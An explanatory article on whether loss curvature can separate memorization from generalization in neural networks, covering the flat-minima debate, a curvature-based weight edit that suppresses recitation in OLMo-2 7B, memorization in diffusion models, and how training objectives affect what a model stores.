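Capacity says how much a model can store, but not whether a particular answer comes from storage. Many researchers have hoped that loss curvature would help with this. If h is the curvature in the direction of one weight, moving that weight by a small amount ε from a minimum raises the loss by about

$$\frac{1}{2}h\varepsilon^2$$

If the curvature h is 1, the weight can move by 0.14 before the loss rises by 0.01. If h is 100, it can move by only 0.014, so it needs ten times the precision, or about 3.3 more bits. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces this argument to work from the 1990s, which proposed that flat minima should generalize better because they take less information to describe. A memorized answer should be at a sharp point, because a small change to the weights can spoil it.

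Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that one can make a minimum sharper without changing the function the network computes. Take a network with one ReLU and two weights, whose output is v × max(wx, 0), and train it to output 1 when x is 1. With the loss ½(vw − 1)², the weights w = 1 and v = 1 fit exactly, and so do w = 10 and v = 0.1. The two networks give the same output for every x, but the largest curvature is

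$$w^2 + v^2$$

which is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second. Since they make identical predictions, the difference in sharpness can't explain any difference in generalization.

*Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) offers a partial reply, which is that rescaling can't make every sharp minimum flat, though it can make a flat one sharp. In the example, w² + v² is at least 2 whenever vw = 1. Rescaling whole layers also doesn't change the ratios between curvatures within a layer. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* points out that rescaling individual units still changes the measures, and describes the general problem as unsolved.

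### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, compared the curvature of directions within a single network instead of the sharpness of different networks. When curvature is averaged over many examples, memorization is associated with flatter directions, whereas it is usually associated with sharpness.

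Suppose there are 100 examples. One direction in the space of weights carries a pattern they all use, and each example has a curvature of 1 along it. Another direction stores one memorized answer, with a curvature of 20 for that example and 0 for the other 99. The average curvature is 1 along the shared direction and only 0.2 along the memorizing one, although the memorizing direction is 20 times as sharp for its own example. Chatterjee's shared gradients add up across examples in a similar way.

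Calculating all the curvatures exactly is impractical. For a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the table of second derivatives has a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two tables of a million entries each. If a is the list of inputs to the matrix for one token and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs, the tables are the averages

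$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^T], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^T]$$

Each eigenvector v_j of A is a pattern in the inputs, with a strength μ_j, and each eigenvector u_i of G is a pattern in the outputs to which the loss is sensitive, with a strength λ_i. Every pair defines one component of the weight matrix, with an estimated curvature of λ_i μ_j:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^T, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^T W v_j$$

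The edit keeps just enough of the highest-curvature components to make up a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the others to zero. If the λs are 4 and 1 and the μs are 9 and 1, the four curvatures are 36, 9, 4 and 1. To keep at least 75% of the total of 50, the edit keeps the first two components and removes the others.

Before editing OLMo-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model with public training data, Merullo and colleagues checked which of its components respond to memorized text. At the input to one late MLP, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. The model therefore uses overlapping weights for the two kinds of text, but in different proportions.

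### Removing the flat components

Merullo and colleagues edited the MLPs in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the curvature. To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorized passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. It did so for 99.9% of the passages before the edit and 3.4% afterward.

They also tested other abilities:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
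| Reciting training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Completing famous historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Evaluating Boolean expressions (true, false, and, or, not) | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Trivia questions with an article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Word problems in arithmetic (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |

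Overall, the model kept 95–106% of its performance on logical reasoning, 74–86% on recalling facts and 66–74% on mathematics. Some logical reasoning tests were exceptions. Accuracy on counting objects, which is in the same collection of tests as the Boolean expressions, fell from 62.4% to 39.6%.

Sometimes the arithmetic deficit was very narrow. In one word problem, the edited model used the same words as the original to work out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Factual recall suffered most for rarely mentioned relations. Accuracy on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed.

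The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of about 0.18 per token. The model could still recite some of the memorized text. When the researchers changed the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They expect that further training could bring back more of the text.

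A simpler edit finds such components without measuring curvature. Using only the weights, it splits a matrix into parts by singular value and removes those with the smallest values. In the 7B model, this lowered recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations, and raised perplexity slightly less than the curvature edit did. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on quotations in a 1B model and in image classification.

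For the image test, Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images. They removed flat components from the first and last MLPs:

| Edit | Random labels reproduced | True labels given to those images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| By singular value | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| By curvature | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

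The network thus had enough information to classify most of the mislabeled images correctly, but the flat components had been overriding it. This network was trained in the ordinary way, unlike those in which Maini and colleagues confined memorization to chosen units. It still classified new images less accurately than a network trained without random labels, which reached 77.2%.

### What a flat component can tell us

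OLMo-2 may have memorized its arithmetic, which would fit Nikankin and colleagues' finding that language models add numbers by combining many narrow heuristics. But average curvature measures how much the loss on the sampled text depends on a component. If only a small part of that text involves addition, even an exact algorithm for addition could rely on components with low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that rarely used directions might contain precise and sophisticated structure.

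Dinh's objection partly applies here too. Rescaling individual units could reorder the components without changing the model's function, so the edit might affect an equivalent model differently. But the changes in recitation and reasoning were observed directly in the edited model, and they don't depend on any general link between flatness and generalization.

The curvature calculation needs no examples of memorized text, but choosing which layers to edit required some.

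### Curvature in image generators

Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured how sharply a diffusion model's loss bends when the pixels of an image change, rather than when the weights change. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and then generates new ones from pure noise. Sule and colleagues trained models on 128 to 4,096 images from ImageNet and on two sets of face photographs, and counted a generated image as a copy if it was much closer to one training image than to any other.

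As training continued, average curvature on the training images rose along with copying, but it began rising before copying started, so it did not clearly show when copying would start. In the face models, a better sign was the point where curvature on held-out images diverged from curvature on training images, which was also when copying sped up.

In the ImageNet models, loss on held-out images kept falling throughout training, even though every model except the one trained on the most images eventually generated only copies of its training images. A model can therefore have good loss on new data even when much of what it generates is memorized.

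In a model that had memorized all its training faces, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model reproduced it. In classifiers, by contrast, researchers had used the curvature around individual images to find duplicates with conflicting labels. Sule and colleagues suggest stopping training when the relative difference between training and held-out curvature peaks, but on ImageNet copying was already common by then. Their evidence comes from two datasets, and their mathematical argument linking curvature to an individual image's influence relies on many assumptions.

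### Trained only to predict the next token

The training objective affects what a language model stores, which bears on the argument people sometimes make that a model "trained only to predict the next token" can only recite or recombine its training text. Tan and colleagues compared ordinary supervised training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that has the model sample its own answers and rewards the correct ones. Both methods brought a small language model to about 94% accuracy on three-digit addition, but the supervised model stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. When the researchers planted random two-digit codes in the training data for another task, the supervised model stored 92% of their bits. The GRPO model stored none, because it rarely guessed a code and so was rarely rewarded for one.

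Next-token loss depends only on the probability a model assigns to the correct token, and the model can raise that probability by recalling a passage, using a common phrase or working out an answer. A billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens can't have lowered its loss mainly by storing passages one at a time, so it must use patterns that many texts share. Those patterns could be as simple as word frequencies, so this argument doesn't establish that the model reasons.

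OLMo-2 7B is a clearer counterexample to the claim that such models only recite. After the edit, it lost nearly all its ability to reproduce memorized passages but evaluated Boolean expressions slightly better than before. A low next-token loss also does not prove that a model has learned to reason. Morris and colleagues trained transformers with the same kind of loss on random tokens, where memorizing the sequences was the only way to do better than chance.
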